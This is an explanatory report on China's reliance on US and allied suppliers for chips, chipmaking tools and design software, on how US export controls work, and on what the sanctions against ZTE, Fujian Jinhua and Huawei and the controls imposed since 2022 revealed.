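# China's dependence on foreign suppliers for advanced computing hardware, and how US trade restrictions exposed it

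## What goes into a phone or an AI computer, and who can cut off the supply?

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. A phone contains dozens of chips, and the computers that train and run AI systems contain many thousands. China assembles most of the world's phones and much of its computing equipment, but it has bought the chips that are hardest to make, and the machines and software for making them, largely from the United States and its allies. Since 2018 the US government has blocked some of these sales, at first to the Chinese telecommunications firms ZTE and Huawei, and from 2022 to China as a whole. Each restriction showed which of the blocked supplies Chinese firms could replace.

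The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2021) at Georgetown University divides the production of a chip into design, manufacturing, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. These stages rely on specialised machines, materials, design software and licensed designs. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Global semiconductor market shares* (2022) counts over 1,000 steps and around 300 materials in the supply chain, with more than 50 points where one region holds over 65% of the world market.

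### From design to device

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's most capable AI processor of 2025, is a useful example for these steps because its suppliers were in several countries. Huawei designed it. Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of what a circuit should do into a layout of billions of transistors, and to check that layout before manufacturing. Two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, lead this market. Designers also license ready-made blocks, known as core intellectual property. Most phone processors, for example, use designs from Arm, a British firm with a Japanese owner. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from around 2021, attributes 96% of EDA software and 52% of core intellectual property to the United States, and another 43% of core intellectual property to Arm. A more recent count, Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply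 chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025), combines software and licensed designs and puts the United States at 68% and the EU at 25%. Lin cautions that control over software and designs may be harder to keep because they cross borders more easily than machines do.

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The factory (a "fab") coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and then projects a circuit pattern onto it through a photomask, which works like a stencil. According to Lin, Japanese firms make 53% of advanced photomasks and American firms make 40%, and two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sell 96% of the machines that apply photoresist. China has only begun to make better grades of photoresist. According to China Daily's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self sufficiency*, one of the first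 Chinese firms to develop photoresist for argon fluoride lithography had just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) in revenue from it in 2024.

The projection step, called lithography, limits how small the circuit can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines have done this work for decades. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength, so they print finer patterns in one exposure. A fab without them can approach the same fineness by exposing the wafer several times, which is slower and costs more. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. The Chinese news article *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that ASML has a single supplier for the machines' mirrors and lenses, the German firm Zeiss.

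After lithography, etching machines carve the printed pattern into the wafer, and deposition machines lay down new films of material, some of them a few atoms thick. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. CSET calculated who sold the machines in 2024:

| Machines, share of 2024 world sales | United States | Japan | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | not given | 17% | 79% | about 4% at most |
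| Deposition | 61% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Dry etching | 59% | 29% | not given | 11% |
| Advanced packaging | 65% | 15% | not given | 7% |

The Chinese figure for lithography is what remains after subtracting the Dutch and Japanese shares. All of these figures are assigned by the location of the parent company's headquarters, according to the documentation of Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, so a machine that an American firm builds in Singapore counts as American. The figures also lag behind recent changes in the market. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers gained further ground in deposition and etching in 2025 but remained weak in lithography. Sources disagree on how far Chinese toolmakers have risen in the world rankings. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026)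 ranks the Chinese firm Naura fifth by 2025 sales, whereas TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the American firm KLA fifth and reports no change in the top five.

Engineers sort fabs by process node, a generation of manufacturing with a name in nanometres. The name is a label and no longer matches any length on the chip, so transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives about 113 million transistors per square millimetre for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and about 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin processors. (Epoch AI calls the SMIC process "7 nm" in one place and "5–7 nm" class in another, which is a fair sign of how loose the names are.)

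The fab then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Some dies have defects and do not work, and the share that work is called the yield. Larger dies are more likely to have a defect. If defects land at random with a density of D per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres has none with a probability of e^(−DA). At an illustrative density of 0.2, a die of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size used in the Ascend 910C, would have no defects 26% of the time, and one of 400 square millimetres 45% of the time. Huawei shrank its dies by about that much for the next model, the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

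An AI processor also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of tiny connections. An undated list by MacroPolo names only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and the American firm Micron. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has since begun production, but Epoch AI judges that its output at the start of 2026 was too small to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. *Semiconductors*, a tracker by the German research institute MERICS, reports that China's world share in memory of all kinds rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years.

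In packaging, makers of AI chips place several logic dies and several stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense wiring, and seal them into one package. They use several dies because no single one can be much larger than about 850 square millimetres. China is in a better position in packaging than at any earlier stage of the chain. CSET counts four Chinese companies among the ten largest firms that package and test chips for others, although, as the table shows, the more advanced packaging lines still run mostly on American and Japanese machines. In the last step, assembly, workers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build the phone or server around them. Much of this happens in China, but Taiwanese companies lead the business, and DIGITIMES's *Global supply chain* news page reported in May 2026 that their lead was growing.

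### Foreign parts, foreign fabs and foreign tools

A Chinese device can depend on foreign suppliers in three ways, and Huawei's Ascend 910C illustrates two of them. Epoch AI cites a teardown in which analysts found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, and logic dies from TSMC. The memory was a finished foreign part that Huawei had no role in making, so if the sellers stop, Huawei must find another seller or do without. The logic dies were a Chinese design made in a foreign fab. If that fab refuses further orders, Huawei keeps the design but has to adapt it to another fab's process, and the only other fab open to it may have an older process and a lower yield.

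In the remaining case, a Chinese fab makes a Chinese design with foreign tools. SMIC has made a 7 nm phone processor and a line of AI chips for Huawei this way, and an article in American Affairs describes the pressure on it to do so by pushing its existing foreign machines to their limits. An embargo on tools takes effect more slowly than an embargo on components, because the machines already in the fab keep running. Problems arise when the fab tries to expand, needs spare parts or tries to move to a finer process.

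Dependence on tools is also the hardest to see, because no teardown reveals it. TechInsights' teardown service, the *Compliance and Supply Chain Monitor*, lists components, the fab behind each chip and the country of origin. It would not list an etching machine, which shapes the silicon but stays in the factory. An analyst can measure the transistors, work out the process node and infer what class of lithography the fab must have used, but cannot identify the machine's brand from the die. A phone containing only Chinese chips may therefore still depend on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment.

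Most of the equipment installed at chip factories in China is foreign, whether measured by number of machines or by purchase value. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese machines made up about 35% of those installed in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. A Korean report, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), gives the same 35% but puts the Chinese share by purchase value at only about 23%. Some of the Chinese equipment is partly foreign too, because toolmakers often buy complex components such as light sources and optics from outside suppliers, as an earlier CSET report explains.

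Customs records can mislead in the same way. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* reports that China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. These shifts mostly reflected new shipping routes rather than new suppliers, and US companies remained a vital source of advanced tools.

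### How Washington can stop a sale abroad

An item over which the US government has export jurisdiction is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The seller of such an item needs a licence only in some cases, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for. A sale that needs a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves it. BIS can also attach conditions or refuse, and for some destinations it announces beforehand that it will apply a presumption of refusal.

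The Entity List names foreign organisations that Washington regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled goods. Its obvious weakness is that firms not on it can keep buying. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) noted that CXMT was still not on the list in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking machines, despite leading China's effort to make HBM.

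These controls can reach a chip made in Taiwan because American jurisdiction extends beyond the US border. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, goods of US origin remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. The regulations also cover foreign goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value: 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries. For certain sensitive equipment, any controlled American content is enough.

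The foreign direct product rule goes further because it can apply to an item with no American content. It covers goods that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, and goods from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List, under one of the footnotes that trigger this rule, orders a processor die from TSMC. If TSMC knows whom the die is for, it needs a US licence, even though it is a Taiwanese company and the die never passes through the United States. The rule applies because TSMC's fab etches wafers on machines built with specified US technology, and the regulations count those machines as a "major component" of the plant. An unfinished wafer needs a licence too. Samsung and SK Hynix also make memory with American machines, so the rule applies to them where a version of it covers the product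 and the buyer.

American firms sell about 60% of the world's deposition and dry etching machines, and an advanced fab would be very hard to equip without them. That market share gives the rule its force. A foreign chipmaker that ignored the rule would risk penalties and an order cutting it off from suppliers it needs for its own production, and few Chinese customers could be worth that risk.

For Dutch and Japanese machines, Washington relies on agreement with allies as well as on US law. The zero threshold for one class of lithography machine bound for advanced Chinese fabs does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024. In effect, the United States defers to allies that control the machines themselves, though their controls may be weaker. McGuire (2025), in congressional testimony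 that argued for stricter rules, complained that neither country had fully matched US controls on advanced Chinese fabs, which could still obtain tools, components and servicing. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems, the more capable kind, to China in 2024.

"Western suppliers" therefore means firms whose sales Washington can restrict, by law or by agreement, including firms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as the United States, the Netherlands and Germany. A narrower definition would leave out too much of the market. According to industry figures reproduced by 凤凰网, which count sales by company headquarters, North American firms have 53% of world chip sales, South Korean firms 21%, Japanese and EU firms about 7% each, and Chinese firms 6%.

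### When does a dependence matter?

How much a supply cut would hurt depends on whether Chinese firms can replace the part, how long that would take, how much performance or volume they would lose, and how long their stocks would last. A large foreign share alone does not show that a cut would hurt.

Estimates of how long China will need vary widely, often because people have different parts in mind. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that China would have advanced lithography by 2030. Shortly before that, Zeiss had said a Chinese EUV machine was about 15 years away. 凤凰网 suggests that they meant different machines, since Huang never mentioned EUV, and adds that each has a business to protect. The earlier CSET report stresses that even once a prototype works, refining it to meet a chipmaker's demands for yield and speed takes years of testing with buyers.

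Huawei's memory supply shows why a measure of China's dependence should also account for the performance lost with a domestic substitute and for stockpiles of foreign parts. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably replaces HBM with a slower kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but moves data at half the rate, and Huawei aims it at the AI work that suffers least from this. Huawei also delayed the shortage by stockpiling and smuggling foreign HBM and logic wafers across 2024 and 2025. It used much of this stock on its 2025 chips and, in Epoch AI's model, will use up the rest in 2026. The Congressional Research Service observes that BIS takes time to write its rules and may signal them in advance, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. Chip output in the first year or two after a cutoff is therefore poor evidence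 of what China can make without the foreign supply.

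## What did the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei reveal between 2018 and 2020?

US sanctions on three Chinese firms showed directly how much a supply cut hurts. The United States cut off supplies to ZTE in April 2018, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, and Huawei in May 2019. ZTE halted its main operations in less than a month, and Jinhua lost the engineers it needed to bring its new factory into full production. Huawei kept growing for more than a year, until a second restriction in 2020 cut it off from the Taiwanese company that made its processors.

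### ZTE runs out of parts

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, violated US sanctions by building networks in Iran with American equipment and shipping equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations of US export rules and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a denial order, a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with goods under US jurisdiction, but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

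ZTE had told US officials that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations, according to the Federal Register's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). In February 2018, BIS asked for details of their pay and positions. ZTE then admitted that it had never sent the letters of reprimand and that all but one of the employees concerned had received a bonus for 2016. BIS activated the suspended export ban on 15 April. The ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018).

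The legal news site JD Supra estimated that 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products were American. ABI Research (2018), a market research firm, took apart one ZTE phone, the folding Axon M, and found that American companies had supplied the cover glass and 60% of the electronics, excluding the display. The two figures are compatible because the first covers everything ZTE made and the second covers a single phone. Neither figure shows which parts ZTE could have replaced.

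Qualcomm supplied the main chips for about half of ZTE's handsets, according to Verdict, but David McQueen of ABI Research thought ZTE might manage without them because it already used processors from Taiwan's MediaTek and China's Spreadtrum in other models. He worried more about the radio front end, the filters, amplifiers and switches between a phone's antenna and its modem, which ZTE could no longer buy from the American firms Qualcomm, Qorvo, Skyworks and Avago. ZTE also stood to lose Google's version of Android. Several Chinese phone makers used an open-source version, but it generally did not support Google's services, which would make the phones hard to sell in the United States. For its network equipment, ZTE bought optical components from two more American suppliers, Lumentum and Acacia, according to Fortune (2018).

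On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased". The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the company had essentially run out of inventory and could not replenish it, and that its network, phone and enterprise divisions had almost stopped selling. Australia's Telstra and other carriers stopped offering ZTE's phones.

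ZTE still had enough cash, according to the same filing. It also had its factories and staff, and TechCentral's *ZTE losses from US ban at least $3bn* (2018) described a plan, named "T0", to restart idle plants within hours of a deal. ZTE lacked parts and software, which makes it an unusually clear example of a company stopped by a supply cutoff. McQueen's point about alternative processors is reasonable, but switching probably could not have helped ZTE in time. Engineers build a phone's circuit board and software around a particular processor, so changing processors means redesigning and retesting the phone, and ZTE had about a month of stock.

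To settle the case and end the ban, ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow at a US bank, on top of the $892 million it had already paid under the 2017 agreement. It also replaced its entire board and senior leadership. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018), ZTE had to accept a compliance team chosen by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and reporting to the bureau for ten years. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July but left ZTE under a new, suspended ten-year ban.

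ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* shows how closely its sales followed the ban:

| ZTE in 2018 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion yuan | 27.5 | 11.9 | 19.3 | 26.7 |

ZTE's revenue fell by 57% from the first quarter of 2018 to the second, but had almost recovered by the end of the year. Revenue for the whole year was 85.5 billion yuan, down 21% from 2017. ZTE reported a net loss of 7 billion yuan, but the $1 billion penalty accounts for much of that, so revenue is a better measure of the harm from the missing parts. The quick recovery is not evidence that ZTE could do without American suppliers, because it was buying from them again. The case does not show whether ZTE would have redesigned its products or gone out of business if the ban had lasted its full seven years.

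### The engineers leave Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, founded in February 2016 with local government money, had built a $6 billion plant in the city of Jinjiang to make dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of phones and computers. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, was developing the technology for Jinhua. By the autumn of 2018 Jinhua still had few products to sell, but it had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was within months of its deadline for starting full-scale production of about 60,000 wafers a month.

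The US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. It gave a partly commercial reason in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018): the plant's extra output, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of US companies that supplied memory for military systems. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to applications for licences to supply Jinhua. The Justice Department also accused Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron.

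Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg report, describes how staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials packed up and left Jinhua's plant on the day of the announcement. Two other American toolmakers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers. The Dutch firm ASML pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Jinhua's employees often learned of the departures only afterwards. The Chinese toolmaker Naura kept delivering machines, and Jinhua looked for other suppliers in Japan and South Korea, but neither could replace ASML's lithography.

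Unlike an established fab, Jinhua could not rely on the machines it had already installed, because they still needed adjustment and the people who knew how to do it worked for the suppliers. A new fab therefore depends on foreign firms for skilled labour as well as equipment, and suppliers can withdraw that labour within hours.

UMC also withdrew, suspending its research for Jinhua on 31 October and idling the related equipment at its own fab in Taiwan. *UMC posts first loss in decade* (Wang, 2019) put the one-time cost at NT$700 million ($22.7 million). More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua went home. In early 2019, Jinhua was expected to stop production by March as its imported materials ran out, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. Jinhua lost its toolmakers, its technology partner and its materials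 within a few months, so we cannot tell from this case which loss did the most damage.

A rival offers a useful comparison. Analysts at Samsung Securities wrote in November 2018 that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and another state-backed DRAM project, in Hefei, to be forced out of the market. The Hefei company, now known as CXMT, stayed off the Entity List and became China's leading DRAM maker. The two companies differed in other ways, so the listing may not explain the whole gap between them. But CXMT's survival does suggest that lack of money or demand was not what stopped Jinhua. (A US court cleared Jinhua of economic espionage in February 2024, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024). By then the listing was more than five years old.)

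### Why Huawei kept producing in 2019

Huawei was much larger than ZTE and had more time to prepare. The Commerce Department added Huawei and nearly 70 affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, as the industry association SEMI noted. This was a year after ZTE's shutdown and seven months after Jinhua was listed. US prosecutors had already charged Huawei over its dealings with Iran. A temporary licence let suppliers keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones, but American companies could no longer freely sell it parts for new ones.

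Huawei's revenue rose by 19% in 2019 to 859 billion yuan, roughly $123 billion, and it shipped about 240 million phones, up from 206 million in 2018. In June 2019 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, had predicted revenue of only about $100 billion in both 2019 and 2020, some $30 billion below the company's plans.

The main reason was that in 2019 a chip made abroad usually came under US jurisdiction only if more than 25% of its content was American. TSMC concluded that the chips it made for Huawei were below that threshold and continued to deliver them. Within weeks of the listing, the American firms Micron and Intel resumed sales of certain products after their lawyers decided that the restrictions did not cover them.

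Huawei could take advantage of this because it designed many of its own chips. Its subsidiary HiSilicon had developed the Kirin processors in Huawei's better phones, along with modems and chips for mobile network equipment. A ban on Qualcomm's processors, which would have forced ZTE to redesign half its phones, affected only part of Huawei's range. Huawei replaced other American parts with its own designs or with Asian ones. UBS and the Japanese firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions found no American parts when they took apart a Mate 30, which Huawei launched in September 2019.

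Huawei also stockpiled supplies, and its inventories rose by about 73% during 2019, to 167 billion yuan. Unlike ZTE in 2018, a company with a stockpile of that size has time to redesign its products.

Huawei did not find a good substitute for Google's software. New models such as the Mate 30 came without Google's apps and app store and sold poorly abroad. Buyers in China hardly noticed, since Google's services were already unavailable there. Huawei made up for the lost foreign sales at home, which a company with a smaller domestic market could not have done.

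### How the 2020 rule stopped the Kirin processors

On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department closed the gap in its export rules that had let TSMC supply Huawei legally. It extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs, regardless of how much American content they contained. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries before a 120-day grace period ended in mid-September.

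Huawei could still have bought phone processors designed by other companies, most obviously MediaTek. The Department restricted this option on 17 August by extending the rule to chips of any design made using American technology or tools, if Huawei was a party to the transaction. Earlier that month Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, had said that the Kirin 9000, due in that autumn's Mate 40, would be the last high-end Kirin because production would end in September.

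No other fab could take over from TSMC, which made the Kirin 9000 on its 5 nm process. SMIC, the only realistic Chinese candidate, was then at 14 nm, at least two generations behind. It also used American machines, so the rule covered its work for Huawei as well. Huawei did not launch another phone with a new high-end Kirin until 2023.

The revenue figures in this table are Huawei's own, as are the shipments for 2018 and 2019. The later shipment figures are analysts' estimates.

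| Huawei | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, billion yuan | 721 | 859 | 891 | 637 |
| Consumer business revenue, billion yuan | 349 | 467 | 483 | 243 |
| Phones shipped, millions | 206 | 240 | about 189 | about 35 |

Huawei's phone shipments fell more suddenly in 2020 than the annual figures show. In the second quarter Huawei shipped more phones than any other company in the world, helped by China's early recovery from the first wave of the pandemic. In the fourth quarter its shipments were more than 40% lower than a year earlier. The full effect on revenue came in 2021, when the consumer business shrank by half. Sales of network equipment to telephone companies fell by only about 7%, probably because network equipment needs far fewer chips than phones do, so the same stockpile lasted longer.

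Part of the decline in Huawei's phone shipments came from the sale of Honor, its brand of cheaper phones. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor to a group of more than 30 dealers and agents, backed by a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Honor had been shipping over 70 million phones a year. Even with 70 million phones subtracted from the 2020 total, Huawei's shipments fell by around 70% in 2021. The sale also raised Huawei's 2021 profit, so that figure is a poor guide to how the restrictions affected the company.

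Huawei said it sold Honor because it lacked parts for its phones, and Honor's recovery after the sale supports this. Honor's new owners were not on the Entity List. By the middle of 2021 it was selling phones with Qualcomm processors and Google's apps, and its sales were recovering. It had kept many of its engineers and dealers, so the recovery most likely came from being able to buy chips again.

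The 2020 restriction hurt Huawei far more than the 2019 one because it removed every substitute for American chips. After the 2019 listing, Huawei could still use its own designs or parts from Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but all of these came from fabs that used American machines. Once the 2020 rule covered chips made with those machines, Huawei had no legal source of advanced processors unless BIS granted a licence. HiSilicon could still design a 5 nm chip, but nobody could make it for them.

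BIS granted some licences. Qualcomm received one in November 2020 to sell 4G processors to Huawei, so Huawei's main phones of 2021 lacked 5G. Huawei's sales after 2020 therefore reflect what the US government chose to allow as well as what Chinese suppliers could make.

### How far the three cases can be compared

ZTE, Huawei and Jinhua faced US restrictions with very different resources, so their cases do not reliably show that Huawei was the least dependent on foreign suppliers and Jinhua the most. ZTE had about a month's supply of parts, while Huawei spent heavily on stockpiling after seeing ZTE shut down. Huawei had an in-house chip designer with years of experience, while Jinhua relied on a partner for its basic technology. ZTE and Huawei could also draw on cash from existing businesses, which Jinhua did not have. ZTE faced a denial order, whereas the other two faced licence requirements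 of varying reach. Because of these differences, the three cases cannot yield a single estimate of how dependent Chinese industry was, or of how long it would have taken to adapt.

The evidence is more consistent on where substitution failed. Each firm was stopped by the loss of inputs that few companies in the world supplied. ZTE lost radio components and licensed software, Jinhua lost machines and the engineers who set them up, and Huawei lost access to advanced manufacturing.

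The trade war of the same years did little to expose this dependence. US tariffs make Chinese goods more expensive for American buyers, but they do not stop Chinese factories from getting the parts they need. By May 2019 the United States had raised tariffs to 25% on more than $250 billion of Chinese goods a year, and SEMI estimated that the increases would cost the chip industry over $750 million annually. Little more than a month into the export ban on ZTE, unnamed insiders said the company alone expected to lose at least 20 billion yuan ($3.1 billion), though the loss it finally reported was well below that.

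### China's own list of 35 technologies

Chinese officials and journalists reacted quickly to the ZTE order. In April 2018, Xi Jinping told scientists that China must rely on itself for core technologies, and *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper run under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, began a series on technologies that China had to import. By July it had published 35 articles, each on a different product or process and what might happen if the foreign suppliers stopped selling. The Ministry of Education posted a summary on its website in September 2020, the month Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) is an English translation of that summary.

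About a third of the entries concern phones and computing:

| Area | Entries on the 2018 list |
|---|---|
| Making chips | lithography machines, photoresist |
| Chips and components | chips, radio-frequency parts for phones, high-end capacitors and resistors |
| Software | operating systems, industrial design software (including EDA), database systems |
| Screens | vacuum evaporation machines for OLED displays, coating materials for transparent electrodes, microspheres that keep the layers of a liquid-crystal panel apart |

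The rest range from aircraft engine housings and bearing steel to electron microscopes and medical scanners.

The list fits the three cases well. The entries on radio-frequency parts and operating systems match the losses McQueen had thought most serious for ZTE, including the same American firms, Skyworks and Qorvo. Lithography machines were the equipment Jinhua could not replace, and China's lack of them is a large part of why no Chinese fab could make the Kirin 9000. *Chokepoints* (2022), Ben Murphy's CSET study of the whole series, concludes that the most acute dependencies were on high-end electronic components and special steels sold by one or a handful of foreign companies. The newspaper's experts would have worried less about heavy reliance on many competing suppliers.

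The series is limited as evidence because journalists chose the topics and did not rank them or measure how much of each product China imported. It also has no article devoted to AI processors or high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted only later. Still, a state newspaper had little reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses to foreign readers, and according to CSET, the articles went largely unnoticed outside the Chinese-speaking world.

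The experts quoted in the series blamed Chinese companies as well as foreign governments and technical difficulty. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* reports that the companies had caused many of the dependencies themselves, because they preferred trusted foreign components to untested or inferior domestic ones. This made sense for each company as long as the foreign parts kept coming, but it left Chinese suppliers with few demanding customers to learn from and little chance to become good enough to replace the imports. After 2018, Chinese buyers had to weigh the risk of a worse domestic part against the risk that Washington would cut off the better foreign one.

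## What have US controls cut off since 2022, and what did each cut reveal?

The sanctions on ZTE, Jinhua and Huawei applied to individual companies. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to restrict sales to China as a whole, and it defined most of the restricted goods by technical thresholds. It has since tightened the rules several times, and they now cover AI chips, machines for advanced fabs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Department has also withdrawn or suspended some measures, in several cases after China limited its exports of rare earths.

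### AI chips above a threshold

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips. TPP, as BIS now calls it, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed in a different format.

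Nvidia designed two chips that it could legally sell in China, the A800 and H800, by keeping its processors at full speed and slowing the links between chips. Slower links matter mainly when thousands of chips train one model together. In 2023 Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. They evidently preferred a slowed Nvidia chip to anything a Chinese company could offer in that quantity.

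The rule also affected Chinese chip designers. Biren, a Shanghai start-up, had designed an AI processor for TSMC to make. TSMC paused production for Biren in October 2022 while it checked whether the chip exceeded the limits, and Biren reportedly changed the design to slow the chip. Huawei had been in a similar position in 2020, with a design that no fab in China could make.

In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from its test for controlled chips, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as a TPP of 4,800 or more. The main control also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could split one powerful processor into several small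 ones and sell each legally. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at 2,400 TPP, or at 1,600 for the denser ones. The 2023 rule also covered sales to foreign offices and subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links, GB per second | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | restricted from October 2022 |
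| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | allowed until April 2025, licensed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | licensed case by case from January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | restricted since its launch |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's total processing performance, but its memory is larger and faster. It is therefore poor for training models but good for running trained ones, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. A threshold based on arithmetic alone left Chinese companies with a useful foreign chip, and they remained dependent on it.

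### Machines for advanced fabs

The October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking machines based on what the buyer would make with them. American suppliers needed a licence to equip a Chinese fab that produced logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or finer, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The rule also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping such a fab, wherever its machines came from.

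American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, within days. Unlike Jinhua in 2018, YMTC kept producing, because it already had a working fab and engineers who knew how to run it.

SMIC also kept its advanced line running. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made on foreign DUV lithography machines. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) widened the controls on chipmaking equipment, requiring a licence to ship some DUV machines to advanced Chinese fabs. Chinese fabs bought what they still could, and China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024. Some of this was ordinary expansion in older kinds of chip, but the rush suggests that Chinese fabs had no good domestic alternative.

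On 2 December 2024 BIS added 24 types of machine and three types of software to the controls, and it put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. The aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons, AI and advanced computing, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception for limited sales to less advanced fabs. This lets American toolmakers keep some Chinese customers, but they must judge what a fab will do with a machine that can often make both older and newer chips.

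Foreign-owned fabs in China need the same machines. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing permission to equip theirs until BIS revoked it at the end of 2025 and replaced it with one-year licences. Even the chips that South Korean companies make in China now depend on yearly US approval.

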